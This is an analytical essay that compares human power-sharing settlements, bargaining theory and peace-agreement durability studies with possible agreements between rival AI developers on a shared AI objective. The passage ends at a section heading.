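# Power-sharing settlements in human politics as precedents for AI value compromise

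## Power-sharing settlements and the bargain between AI builders

Rival developers of powerful AI have not yet agreed on whose values it should serve, so there is no direct evidence of whether such an agreement would hold. But rivals in politics, war and business have long made similar bargains, in which each side wanted everything and settled for part of it. A power-sharing settlement is a negotiated agreement that guarantees rivals shares of power instead of letting one take all of it. Some last, such as Belgium's constitutional requirement, in force since 1970, that the cabinet have equal numbers of Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers, with the possible exception of the prime minister. Others fail quickly, such as the agreement that Sierra Leone's government and rebels signed at Lomé in July 1999, which had collapsed by the following May.

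The parties to an AI bargain would be builders, meaning companies or states that develop frontier AI. They would give the AI a compromise objective, a single goal that serves several parties in agreed proportions, instead of racing to decide whose goals it serves. The reason to compromise is that racing is dangerous. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, identify three dangers in a race between states to build AI far more capable than people: a rival may get there first, the race may start a war, and humanity may lose control of the technology. At most one contestant can win, and even the winner would lose out if humanity lost control. A builder that takes these risks seriously might well prefer a secure share in the AI's objective to a chance of setting all of it.

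It is less obvious who would have to sign. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the Washington think tank Center for American Progress, describes a domestic race between companies and an international one between Washington and Beijing. An agreement between the two governments would achieve little if their own companies could ignore it, and the governments could keep racing if only the companies signed.

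### Four families of precedent

A consociation is a constitution that shares power among communities. The political scientist Arend Lijphart gave the idea its standard form. In "Consociational Democracy" (1969), he defined it as "government by elite cartel", meant to stabilize a democracy with a fragmented political culture. *Democracy in Plural Societies* (1977) broke it into four elements. The first and most important is a grand coalition, in which the leaders of all the significant communities govern together. A mutual veto lets each community block decisions that affect its vital interests. Proportionality governs the allocation of seats, civil service jobs and public money. Segmental autonomy lets each community run its own internal affairs, often including its schools. The parties thus share offices and the budget that comes with them. Belgium, Lebanon and post-1998 Northern Ireland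 are the usual examples, and critics have long complained that the vetoes cause deadlock.

Civil war settlements often share out offices too, but deciding what happens to the armies is harder. The two armies have to merge, or one has to disband. Mozambique's 1992 peace agreement planned a new national army with half its soldiers from the government's forces and half from the Renamo rebels. Until such a plan is complete, each side could still restart the war and knows that the other could too.

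Nuclear control plans are bargains over a technology. The most ambitious, the American Baruch Plan of 1946, would have put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under an international authority, but it never came into force. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was more modest and less even-handed. Five states kept their nuclear weapons and promised to negotiate disarmament, while the other members agreed not to acquire them in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Much of what states share under such a treaty is restraint, since each benefits when the others do not build weapons.

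In a cartel, firms or states that would otherwise undercut one another agree to limit output or keep prices up. They commonly give each member a quota, as the oil exporters of OPEC do. Most legal systems forbid private cartels, so members cannot take a cheat to court and have to police the agreement themselves. This makes cartels a useful comparison for two superpowers in dispute, which also have no dependable judge.

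### The commitment problem

Suppose an old man offers his niece his house if she will look after him for the rest of his life. Both would be better off with this arrangement. But if he signs the house over today, she can stop looking after him and still own it. If he keeps it until he dies, she may nurse him for ten years and then find that he left it to somebody else. Even if both are sincere now, each can see that the other will later gain by breaking the promise, so they make no deal, and he hires a stranger while she goes on renting.

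This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it. Families can solve it with a contract that a court will enforce, but states and rebel armies mostly cannot. James Fearon, in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), used the problem to explain why states sometimes fight when both would do better by bargaining. If one is growing stronger, it cannot credibly promise not to use its strength later, and the other may prefer to fight while it still can. AI also seems likely to make it harder for each side to judge the other's strength, which is a separate problem. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles and that measurements of its abilities are often very inaccurate, so two sides might go to war each thinking that it would win. Better information would help with that, but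 it would not solve the commitment problem, which the uncle and his niece face even though they understand their situation perfectly.

The problem could be severe for AI builders. Suppose two builders, one slightly ahead, agree on an objective that gives the leader's goals 60 per cent of the weight and the other's 40 per cent, and the one behind shuts down its own project as part of the deal. A year later, the leader's system gives it a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower all rivals. It is then unclear what would protect the other builder's 40 per cent. Rendall and colleagues explain that such a lead could emerge quickly if AI systems took over the work of improving AI, with each generation speeding up the next.

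How bad this is depends on whether leads of that size are possible, and the experts Rendall and colleagues cite disagree. Some worry that advanced AI could neutralise an enemy's nuclear deterrent by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by making a leakproof missile defence possible. Fearon thinks that countermeasures would defeat such schemes even if a superintelligence devised them. Others expect spies to erase any lead before it could matter. If the doubters are right, an AI bargain looks more like ordinary arms control, in which a cheated party can still hit back. Either way, a state that believes it is about to lose its deterrent may be quick to use its weapons in a crisis. More hopefully, Rendall and colleagues mention that advanced AI might let countries bind themselves in ways that they cannot now. If that worked, AI builders would have a remedy that no government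 or rebel army ever had.

### The parts of a settlement

The parties to nearly every power-sharing settlement have to answer the same seven questions, whether or not they write the answers down. The table lists the questions in the order of the later sections.

| Part | What the parties must settle | The same question between builders |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | How much does each party get? | What are the weights, the numbers that say how much each party's goals count in the compromise objective? |
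| Disarmament | Who gives up the means of fighting on, and who goes first? | Who halts its own training runs or hands over its chips first? |
| Detection and punishment | How do the others find out about defection (breaking the agreement for one's own gain, openly or in secret), and what do they do about it? | Could anyone spot a hidden model or an altered objective in time to respond? |
| Guarantors | Does an outside party promise to enforce the settlement or protect its members? | Is anyone outside the deal strong enough to restrain a leading builder? |
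| Vetoes | What can one party block on its own? | Can one builder stop a change to the objective, or an action by the AI? |
| Membership | Who has a seat, and can those without one become spoilers, groups that try to wreck the settlement? | What happens to smaller companies, other states and everybody who builds nothing? |
| Revision | How do the parties change the terms, or end them? | Can anyone still change the objective once the system is running? |

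An agreement with a weak answer to one question needs stronger answers to the others. A cartel has no guarantor, so its survival depends on detecting cheating. A peace agreement backed by peacekeepers can survive with less trust over who disarms first, at least while the peacekeepers stay.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The 2026 agreements between the two leading AI powers are thin compared with that list. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads for the United States, dismissed a pause in development, in remarks quoted by the Center for American Progress: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." His reasoning is close to the uncle's about his niece, that restraint doesn't help the side that shows it unless something holds the other side to the same. The two governments still held a first dialogue on AI during that month's trade consultations,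 according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

The main step came out of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later in September. The White House announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in which the two countries would exchange views on risks and benefits. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use it, as Ben Berkowitz reported for Axios in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). But the English text from China's State Council, which ChinaTechNews.com printed beside the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), uses "AI" throughout. The difference is small and probably harmless, but it shows how soon two versions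 of one short agreement can differ.

A larger gap is that neither government defined an incident. Berkowitz found it unclear what would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, wrote that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", in a post that appears in Stan (2026), *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The Associated Press judged in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), carried by ABC News, that the summit had produced no major breakthrough, though some analysts valued the move from talks between leaders to working groups, which might continue even if goodwill between the leaders fades.

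The US and China made a little more progress in November. On the 10th, Bessent told an audience in New York that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the two governments had still not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. In the Reuters account, published in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent applies this to "any military decisions" at one point and to "major"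 military actions at another, which would be a much narrower commitment. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention a military understanding, but reports that Xi called on both countries to coordinate against safety risks and keep AI under human control. In the same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. The leaders are due to meet next in Miami in mid-December.

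All of this concerns risk and communication, not the values of an AI or whose goals it should serve. The omission looks deliberate on both sides. In a post before the September talks, China's state broadcaster called for a line between genuine security threats and "merely technological competition", according to the Center for American Progress, and Bessent insisted in November that the military understanding had nothing to do with competition. The two governments are willing to discuss shared dangers as long as they don't have to discuss the competition itself. A compromise objective would be an agreement about that competition, because it would settle in advance who gets what from winning. In the table's terms, the incident channel is only part of a detection system, with no agreement on what counts as an offence and no penalty for committing one.

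Some companies have gone further than their governments, but on the pace of AI development. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI firms signed a letter asking the US government to support international efforts to pace the automation of AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing". Two companies could slow down together and still disagree completely about what their systems should be for.

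### Comparing by mechanism

There is little evidence about bargains between AI builders themselves, so much of the argument relies on older political settlements, and it is easy to infer too much from them. The mechanisms that made those settlements succeed or fail can carry over to builders, but a power-sharing cabinet does not otherwise resemble a trained AI system in any way that matters. A settlement's failure is a warning to builders only if its cause would also be present between them, and the same condition applies to learning from successes.

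Take the rebels who refuse to hand in their weapons because, once they have, nothing stops the government from arresting them. A state that gave up its AI programme under a deal with a stronger rival could be exposed in just this way. Two companies in the same country are in a different position, since they live under a government that can protect them from each other and under courts that can enforce a contract. The precedent might therefore hold for Washington and Beijing and fail for two laboratories in California. (Even there the law is a mixed blessing. A court may refuse to enforce an agreement in which competitors promise to hold back, so "lawful" is not an idle word in Anthropic's formula.)

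Successful precedents need the same check. Inspectors could verify limits on missiles partly because missiles are large objects that people can count. The arms control record should reassure AI builders only once something in AI, perhaps the chips, has been shown to be countable in the same way. Cartels often hold together because their members expect to keep dealing with each other, and the others can punish a cheat by flooding the market. A builder with a decisive strategic advantage might not have to fear retaliation. If leads of that kind are possible, an AI bargain would lack this deterrent when it needed it most.

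## How rivals could agree on one objective for AI

Whether a bargain between AI builders would hold depends partly on what they had agreed to. Economists have a theory of what two rivals will accept when both would rather settle than fight, and a few writers on AI have applied it to an AI's goals. In this theory, each party has a utility function, which gives every possible outcome a number for how much that party wants it. The parties work out what they would get without a deal, look for arrangements they both prefer to that, and choose one. When they build the AI to carry out that arrangement, they have a choice they would not have with a cabinet or an army.

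### What each side expects without a deal

Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, works out what rivals should settle for using the example of two movements racing to build the first AI powerful enough to decide the future. Deep ecologists want to keep wild ecosystems as they are. Animal welfarists want to end the suffering in those ecosystems, even if that means eliminating most wildlife. Each movement scores its own victory at 100 and the other's at 0. If each has a 50 per cent chance of winning, each has an expected score of 50. This is the disagreement point, what each party expects to get without a deal, and neither should accept less.

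If the ecologists' chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, they will insist on at least 80, and the welfarists will have to settle for something above 20. This happens even though neither view has become more or less convincing. Tomasik concludes that "might makes right" in such bargains, even if people would prefer an equal say, and finds the same point in Fearon's work on war. A small movement that expects to grow should also be slow to settle, like start-up founders who turn down an early takeover offer.

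The danger of racing lowers the disagreement point. Suppose that racing carries a one-in-five chance that humanity loses control of the AI and both movements score 0. Two equal rivals then expect 40 each instead of 50, so both do better under any deal that gives each of them more than 40. For AI builders, this risk could be the most important part of the calculation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that it matters far less which group's values a superintelligence has than whether it has any group's values. But MIRI also observes that developers disagree widely about how hard it is to give an AI the intended values. A builder that expects this to be easy will see less reason to compromise.

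### Where the gains come from

*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a possible deal between the United States and China. Each country has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage. Without a deal, the winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If they make a deal, each would control 5,000.

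Whether a country should prefer the deal to the race depends on how much it values extra resources. Forethought assumes logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same. On this scale, 1 unit scores 0, 10 units score 1 and 10,000 units score 4. The race gives each country an even chance of scoring 4 or 0. The average is 2, which is the score of 100 units. Each country should therefore prefer any guarantee of more than 100 units to the race, and an even split gives it 5,000.

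With uneven odds, the favourite demands more:

| Favourite's chance of winning | Favourite needs at least | Underdog needs at least | Left over to bargain about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 |

A country would accept half as long as its chance of winning was no more than about 92 per cent, so a deal is possible even when both sides are very overconfident. If each country puts its own chance at 90 per cent, at least one of them is badly wrong, but their demands still add up to less than 8,000 units and they can make a deal. At 95 per cent each, they would demand more than 12,000 units in total, which is more than there is to divide, and no deal would be possible.

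Forethought recommends bargaining early, because the amount left to bargain about tends to shrink as the odds become clearer. Suppose two countries have even odds today, but within a year one of them will pull ahead to 90 per cent, and nobody knows which. They have 9,800 units to bargain about today and will have 6,016 next year, whichever country leads. A country that is already ahead has some reason to wait, since its leverage should grow. But its rival can offer it a larger share now, using units that would be lost by waiting.

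The gain from compromise depends on utility being logarithmic. If utility is linear, so that every unit is worth as much as the last, an even chance of 10,000 or 1 is worth about 5,000 units, about the same as an even split. Compromise then helps only if conflict wastes resources. With a 10 per cent chance that the race leaves both countries with nothing, the gamble is worth about 4,500 units to each, and they have roughly 1,000 to share by avoiding it. Some parties would prefer the gamble. Tomasik imagines an agent that wants to build one enormous happy brain and values it by the square of its size. Half the matter in the universe would give this agent only a quarter of the value, so it would rather toss a coin for all of it. Tomasik thinks that such agents are rare.

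We can only guess which of these descriptions fits a real builder. A government that mainly wants its people safe and rich could get nearly everything it wants from a small part of what advanced AI might produce, so something like the logarithm seems reasonable. A group that wanted to fill the universe with the best possible lives would never have enough. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives a reason to expect more groups like this in future, which is that as people become enormously rich, they may turn to the wishes that take the most resources to satisfy.

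Parties with linear utility can still gain if they want different things. In another of Tomasik's examples, one side wants planets for iron to make paperclips, and the other wants stars for energy to run simulations of happy minds, so they can swap. Sometimes the same resources can serve both sides, which the 2025 Forethought essay calls a "hybrid good". If one group cares only about bliss and another mainly about wisdom, a society of blissful, wise people might give each group far more than half of what it wants. According to the essay, this probably won't work often between parties with linear utility and very exact tastes. Two people who worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

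### Choosing one deal

There are usually many deals that both sides prefer to fighting. Tomasik's ecologists care more about big animals and the variety of species than about the number of insects, so the welfarists can prevent a lot of suffering before the ecologists mind very much. In Tomasik's formula, if the welfarists get a utility of W, the ecologists can get 100 − W²/100. With even odds of winning a race, each side expects 50 from it, so both prefer a deal that gives the welfarists between 50 and about 71.

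John Nash proposed a way to choose in "The Bargaining Problem" (1950). The parties should take the deal that makes this product as large as possible:

(u_A − d_A)(u_B − d_B)

Here u_A and u_B are the utilities that parties A and B get from the deal, and d_A and d_B are their utilities at the disagreement point, so each bracket is one party's gain from the deal. If either party gains nothing, the product is zero. Nash derived the rule from a few conditions, including that parties in identical positions should do equally well and that the result should not depend on the scale a party uses to score outcomes.

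With even odds, the product of the two sides' gains is largest when the welfarists get about 61 and the ecologists about 63. When the ecologists have an 80 per cent chance of winning, the best deal by this measure in Tomasik's table gives the welfarists about 34 and the ecologists about 88. The weaker side gains more from the deal, 14 points against 8, but still ends up with much less than the stronger side because it started from 20 rather than 80.

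An AI could maximise a weighted sum of the parties' utilities instead of the product of their gains. At the deal that maximises the product, a small shift along the curve of possible deals leaves the product unchanged, because the utility A loses in the shift, multiplied by B's gain from the deal, equals the utility B wins, multiplied by A's gain from the deal. The same deal therefore maximises a weighted sum in which the weight on A's utility is B's gain and the weight on B's utility is A's gain, provided the curve bulges outwards, as Tomasik's does. With even odds, the weights are about 55 per cent for the welfarists and 45 per cent for the ecologists. If the ecologists' chance of winning rises to 80 per cent, their weight rises only to 60 per cent.

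A weight is also meaningless without a scale for the utility it multiplies. If the ecologists scored their victory at 1,000 instead of 100, the AI would need to give each of their points a tenth as much weight to produce the same result. So two governments that announced a 60-40 objective would have settled very little until they also agreed on how to measure each side's utility.

The mathematics also doesn't explain where the weights should come from before the parties have struck a bargain. Matveenko (2011), in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights*, credits Lloyd Shapley with linking Nash's solution to weighted sums in 1969 and notes that the link leaves this question open. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, since closed, looked for a single correct way to resolve negotiations and found problems with every weighting, according to *Gains from trade*, a forum post about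 the project. Theorists also disagree on how to extend Nash's approach to three or more parties. AI developers might end up passing these disagreements on to their systems. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) considers two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them and deploy them without coordinating. If one system would accept only Nash's solution and the other only equal weights, they could fail to agree even though both preferred either deal to none.

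Threats are a worse problem. Suppose the ecologists could credibly threaten to make failed negotiations worse for the welfarists, who would then expect only 20 without a deal instead of 50, while the ecologists still expected 50. Nash's product would then be largest at about 48 for the welfarists and 77 for the ecologists, leaving the welfarists with less than they had expected from an honest race. In its 2025 essay, Forethought warns that even a small number of threats carried out could cancel much of the value of bargaining. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a party may also persuade the other to give it more weight by exaggerating how well it would do alone.

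### Splitting resources or merging goals

Once the parties have agreed on their shares, they can implement them in two ways. In a resource split, each party keeps its own goals and controls an agreed share of resources, such as computing power or the wealth AI later produces. Alternatively, the parties can build one AI with a compromise objective.

In *trade or merge?*, a post to a mailing list about advanced AI, Dai (2008) compares AIs choosing between trading and merging to companies facing the same choice. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some good deals because each hides information from the other. Merging avoids some of these problems but creates others, because managers and employees pursue their own interests. Dai suggests that two AIs could merge without this drawback by building a third AI to maximise a weighted average of their utility functions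 and giving it all their information and physical assets. They would need to check the new AI only once, while building it, which Dai thinks would be much easier than verifying what code an existing AI is running. If so, AIs might keep merging until only one was left.

A resource split leaves each party with the means to defect, so someone has to monitor both for as long as the split lasts. A completed merger leaves no separate party to defect. Tomasik gives the example of settling space. Factions could each take a region, or they could send out identical probes that all carry the same compromise, which would prevent any faction from cheating by grabbing more than its share. No power-sharing constitution has produced a complete merger. Belgium's Dutch-speaking and French-speaking ministers share a cabinet, but they still have separate parties and separate voters.

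A completed merger also leaves no party with the means to insist on a correction if the builders made a mistake in the objective, or if one of them later realised that it had misunderstood its own wishes. A party to a resource split can at least change its mind about what to do with its own part. The merging parties would therefore have to catch any mistake during Dai's single inspection, which may be hard. Dai assumed AIs with utility functions that somebody could write down and average, but Critch accepts that people find it notoriously difficult to specify what they want. In practice, the machine would have to learn what the parties want from the parties themselves, who have reasons to misreport it.

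The case for merging is stronger where hybrid goods exist, since a single AI can look for uses of resources that serve everybody. But a split can do nearly as well if the parties want different places. In one of Forethought's examples, people with ordinary tastes get the Milky Way, and a small group of utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, get all the other reachable galaxies. Both groups come close to the best future they could imagine.

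Builders would probably end up somewhere in between. The United States and China could merge their AIs without merging their armies, but each could then still attack the shared system or secretly build another. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) concede that the parties usually go on existing in the same world as the AI they build, and leave that complication to future work. Forethought's 2026 paper describes a more gradual route, in which two powers combine overlapping functions one at a time and come to depend on each other, as European Union members did with trade policy and, in many cases, their currencies. A joint US-China laboratory would be a step in this direction, as would a jointly built AI that enforced a split.

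In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, published two months after the first post, Dai (2008) identified a problem with the merger itself. In the example, one AI wants paperclips and another wants staples. Each scores 1 if at least 60 per cent of the universe becomes its favourite object, and 0 otherwise. Splitting the universe in half would score 0 for both. A merged AI that maximises the sum of the two scores is no better as a compromise, because it will pursue whichever goal is more likely to succeed, even if the difference is tiny. The AI with the less likely goal can foresee this and will refuse to merge.

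Both AIs would agree to toss a coin. But under the standard theory of rational choice, tossing a coin between two options is never better than taking the better one, so a merged AI that followed the theory would have no reason to toss. Critch's model avoids this problem by letting the AI make one random choice before it sees anything and then stick to it. The AI itself would have to make this choice, because if the parties tossed the coin before building it, the loser could withdraw.

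### When the parties expect different things

Dai's other example involves different beliefs. Two AIs find a locked safe and can pay a dollar to try a combination. Each is 90 per cent sure of a different combination. Each values the contents at 3 and the dollar at 2, so each would pay to try its own combination, which it expects to be worth 2.7. If they merge and average their beliefs, the new AI gives each combination a 45 per cent chance. A guess is then worth only 1.35, less than the dollar, so the merged AI tries neither. The original AIs would foresee this and stay separate.

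The economist John Harsanyi showed that if the parties share the same beliefs, an efficient AI, one that leaves no way to help one party without hurting the other, maximises a sum of their utilities with fixed weights. Critch proved that when their beliefs differ, the weights must change. The AI must use each party's own beliefs, not an average, to judge how well an action serves that party, and it must shift weight over time towards whichever party better predicted what the AI would observe.

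A robot that gives fixed weights to two people's interests can miss a deal that both would prefer. For example, Alice is 90 per cent sure that the robot she shares with Bob will see a red cake, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will see a green one. Each values half the cake at 20 and all of it at 30. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 27. Both would gladly make this bet, though neither cares about the colour itself. A robot with fixed weights cannot carry out the bet, because it divides the cake the same way whatever the colour. It cuts the cake in half if the weights are nearly equal, and gives all of it to one person if they are very unequal.

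After each observation, the AI multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had given to what the AI saw. Suppose two builders start with equal weights, and one forecasts an event at 80 per cent and the other at 20. If the event occurs, their weights become 4 to 1, and if a second event with the same forecasts also occurs, they become 16 to 1. Before the first event, both builders like this arrangement because each trusts its own forecast. They cannot both be right, but each calculates that its share of the weight will rise from 50 per cent to an average of 68 per cent after the first event.

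The multiplication is the one in Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs given new evidence, and Critch's proof depends on this. An AI that serves Alice and Bob efficiently behaves exactly like a single person who is unsure which of them is right about both the facts and the goals. Evidence for Alice's view of the facts then also counts as evidence for her goals. Critch calls this link between facts and values a useful fiction, because it lets the merged AI follow the standard theory after all, with a very odd belief built in. In the safe example, such an AI could try both combinations, judging each by the beliefs of the party that proposed it, and give the contents to whoever was right.

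The attraction for AI builders is that optimists and pessimists about the technology could sign the same deal, each expecting to be proved right. Critch and Russell hope that this would make a shared AI more appealing than a race. But the result assumes that each party knows what the other believes and still sees no reason to change its mind. Tomasik expects very rational parties to resolve most disagreements about facts, in which case the weights would stay where they began. If the builders are secretive, the more likely problem is that one knows more than the other. A builder that has studied its own unreleased models might take most of the weight by winning bets that its rival would have refused with the same information. Critch suggests that a party might give up some weight in exchange for information, but offers no procedure for such a trade.

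A later paper, *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023), raises the further objection that the bets make people worse off overall when the AI is better informed than the parties it serves. An AI that already knew the colour of the cake would still have to act on Alice's and Bob's mistaken forecasts. This is a serious objection because a superintelligence is meant to know more than its makers. Pitis recommends that the parties try to agree on the probabilities instead.

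Pitis's main result is that an AI cannot both serve parties with different degrees of patience and keep to its plans if its reward depends only on the present situation and what it does next. Suppose an AI serves two goals, play and work. A day of play is worth 0.5 and a day of work 0.3, but the value of play halves with each day of delay, while the value of work falls by a tenth. Playing today and working ever after scores 3.20, and working from the start scores 3.00, so the AI plays today. Tomorrow the same calculation will favour one more day of play, so the AI puts off work for ever and scores 1.00, the worst result of the three. To keep to its plans, the AI needs some memory of the past, which Pitis supplies with one extra number for each goal. But keeping to the plan puts the impatient party at a disadvantage. After five days, play has only about a twentieth of the weight, relative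 to work, that it had at the start. A company that has to satisfy investors this year should consider this before it shares an objective with a state that plans for the next century.

In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) built a small AI that settles bets in this way and tested what happens to the loser. The AI moves around a grid. One party wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that its moves always work. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that one move in five fails. In a world where every move worked, the AI first headed for goal 2. After eight successful moves, the first party's belief was about six times more likely, relative to the other's, than at the start, and the AI turned towards goal 1. In a world where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first party had believed that was impossible,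 so its weight dropped to zero, and no later observation could raise it again.

Desai and colleagues also used simulations to estimate how much reward the losing party would still expect at each step. The estimate fell sharply once the AI turned away from that party's goal, and they warn that the party may then be tempted to end the cooperation. Critch and Russell had similarly noted that such contracts work only if the parties still honour them after the bets are settled. A builder that has kept its own chips can start racing again, but one that handed everything over in a full merger cannot, so it should be very sure of its forecasts before it signs.

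## How long past settlements have lasted

Builders who merged their projects completely would need the bargain to hold permanently. Most settlements between people have ended much sooner. Many peace agreements and cartels collapse within a year or two, a fair number last a decade, and a few outlive everyone who signed them. Researchers have measured how long settlements last in some detail, but they disagree about what to count, which is partly why they also disagree about whether sharing power helps them last.

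### Civil war settlements

Hartzell and Hoddie (2007), in *Crafting Peace*, count 108 civil wars that stopped, at least for a time, between 1945 and 1999. One side won 55 of them, and 38 ended in a negotiated settlement. Fighting resumed after 32 of the victories (58 per cent) and 13 of the settlements (34 per cent). Another 11 wars ended in truces, which stopped the fighting but postponed the question of who would govern, and five of those broke down. The US-China talks of 2026 resemble the truces more than the settlements.

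These percentages do not prove that settlements are safer than victories. Greece had been at peace for fifty years when the data ended, and Kosovo for seven months, yet each counts as one success. The wars also differed in severity, since those that ended in victory had killed an average of 170,706 people in battle, about twice as many as those that ended in a settlement. Hartzell and Hoddie therefore recommend survival analysis, which compares cases of the same age and treats a peace that still holds when the data end as having lasted at least that long. Its results are usually hazard ratios. If a provision has a hazard ratio of 0.5, agreements with it are half as likely to break down at any given time as similar agreements without it.

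*Why Peace Endures* (Caplan, 2017) used survival analysis on 205 periods of peace since 1990 and found that settlements are more likely to break down than victories, although the raw percentages suggest the opposite. It also found that it is hard to explain statistically why any peace endures.

Hartzell and Hoddie's best-known finding is that peace is more likely to last when a settlement shares or divides more dimensions of state power. The four dimensions they list are political, military, territorial and economic. *Institutionalizing Peace* (Hartzell and Hoddie 2003) found this pattern in 38 negotiated settlements, and their later book reaches the same conclusion. They explain that each dimension closes off a way for one side to threaten the other. A party with cabinet seats, for example, is still in danger if its rival controls the whole army. Making concessions also means giving up power,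 so a leader who makes many of them gives some evidence of sincerity. If this held for AI builders, they should share control of the chips and the profits as well as agree on the weights in a compromise objective.

The finding became close to orthodoxy, and Fontana, Kartsonaki and colleagues (2020) tested it on a larger collection of agreements in *The dataset of Political Agreements in Internal Conflicts (PAIC)*. PAIC contains 286 agreements from 60 countries, signed between 1989 and 2016. They scored each agreement from 0 to 6 by how many kinds of power-sharing it promised, and checked whether violent conflict returned within five years. Each extra kind was associated with a 17 per cent lower risk (hazard ratio 0.833), but the result was not statistically significant. Given the standard error, the result is compatible with anything from a reduction of about 40 per cent to an increase of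 almost 20 per cent, so Hartzell and Hoddie could still be right, but power-sharing could also make no difference.

When Fontana and colleagues tested the six kinds of power-sharing separately, only power-sharing in commissions, such as the one that oversaw the ceasefire in Burundi, had a significant effect, with a hazard ratio of 0.359. They suggest that commissions help because they often start work early and can take the blame for unpopular decisions. But the result may be luck, since six tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold have about a one-in-four chance of producing at least one positive result even if nothing has any effect. If the finding is real, it should encourage AI builders, who could set up a joint commission much more easily than a joint AI.

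### Expensive promises and kept promises

Builders would benefit from knowing whether a settlement should demand a lot from its members. DeRouen and co-authors argue in *The Duration of Civil War Peace Agreements* (2009) that agreements end sooner when the government makes large concessions. A government that has given away too much will want to renegotiate. The rebels may strike first, either because they foresee this or because they tire of waiting for what the government promised. Integrating rebels into the army and granting autonomy to regions made agreements from 1989 to 2005 last longer. Sharing the central government seemed to shorten them, but the effect was not statistically significant. The results fit the theory only if governments give up little by integrating rebels into the army and granting autonomy, and a lot by sharing the central government.

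Jarstad and Nilsson (2008), in *From Words to Deeds*, found a similar pattern but gave the opposite explanation. They regard a cabinet post as an easy concession. Merging armies or giving up control of territory is harder, and a party that does it shows that it is serious. Both teams found that settlements with military and territorial provisions last longer, so the pattern looks fairly solid, but it doesn't show whether builders should make their deal easy to keep or require difficult concessions at the start.

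Of 83 agreements signed between 1989 and 2004, 70 promised some form of power-sharing, and Jarstad and Nilsson also recorded which promises the parties had fully kept within five years. Peace was much more likely to last where the parties had carried out military or territorial provisions, while carrying out political ones made no significant difference. Hoddie and Hartzell's *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (2003) had found the same benefit from full implementation in 16 agreements with military provisions.

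The effect is suspiciously large, though. The hazard ratio for military provisions in *From Words to Deeds* is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸. Ratios that small normally appear when no case in the group has failed, which means the ratio can't be properly estimated. The direction of causation is also unclear, because parties that finish merging their armies may be the ones that intended to keep the peace anyway.

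### Violence month by month

A settlement can reduce violence without ending it, which studies that measure only how long peace lasts will miss. In *Building Bridges to Peace*, Mueller and Rauh (2022) tracked monthly deaths in more than 170 countries around the signing of 440 power-sharing agreements. Almost 90 per cent of the agreements did not stop political violence completely. But in the six months after signing, the share of months with at least one death was 8 per cent lower than in the six months before, and the intensity of violence was 18 per cent lower.

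The effect on violence faded quickly, perhaps because many of these agreements were only steps in a negotiation. New agreements replaced more than half of them within ten months. Mueller and Rauh found better results for the 73 comprehensive agreements, in which the parties tried to resolve the conflict as a whole. Over twelve months, violence became about 10 per cent less frequent and 30 per cent less intense, and the effect seemed to grow with time.

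Mueller and Rauh (2024) matched countries that signed power-sharing agreements with countries that had faced a similar risk of conflict and had not signed, because a before-and-after comparison cannot show what would have happened without an agreement. With this method, they found that the likelihood of violence fell by 20 percentage points and battle deaths by 60 per cent, according to *Power-sharing agreements*, a summary from Economic Policy, the journal that published the work. Their before-and-after comparison had given much smaller reductions of 5 percentage points and 18 per cent. Power-sharing does not account for the whole reduction in either case, since foreign aid and other outside help often arrive at about the same time as an agreement.

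### Who gets offered a share

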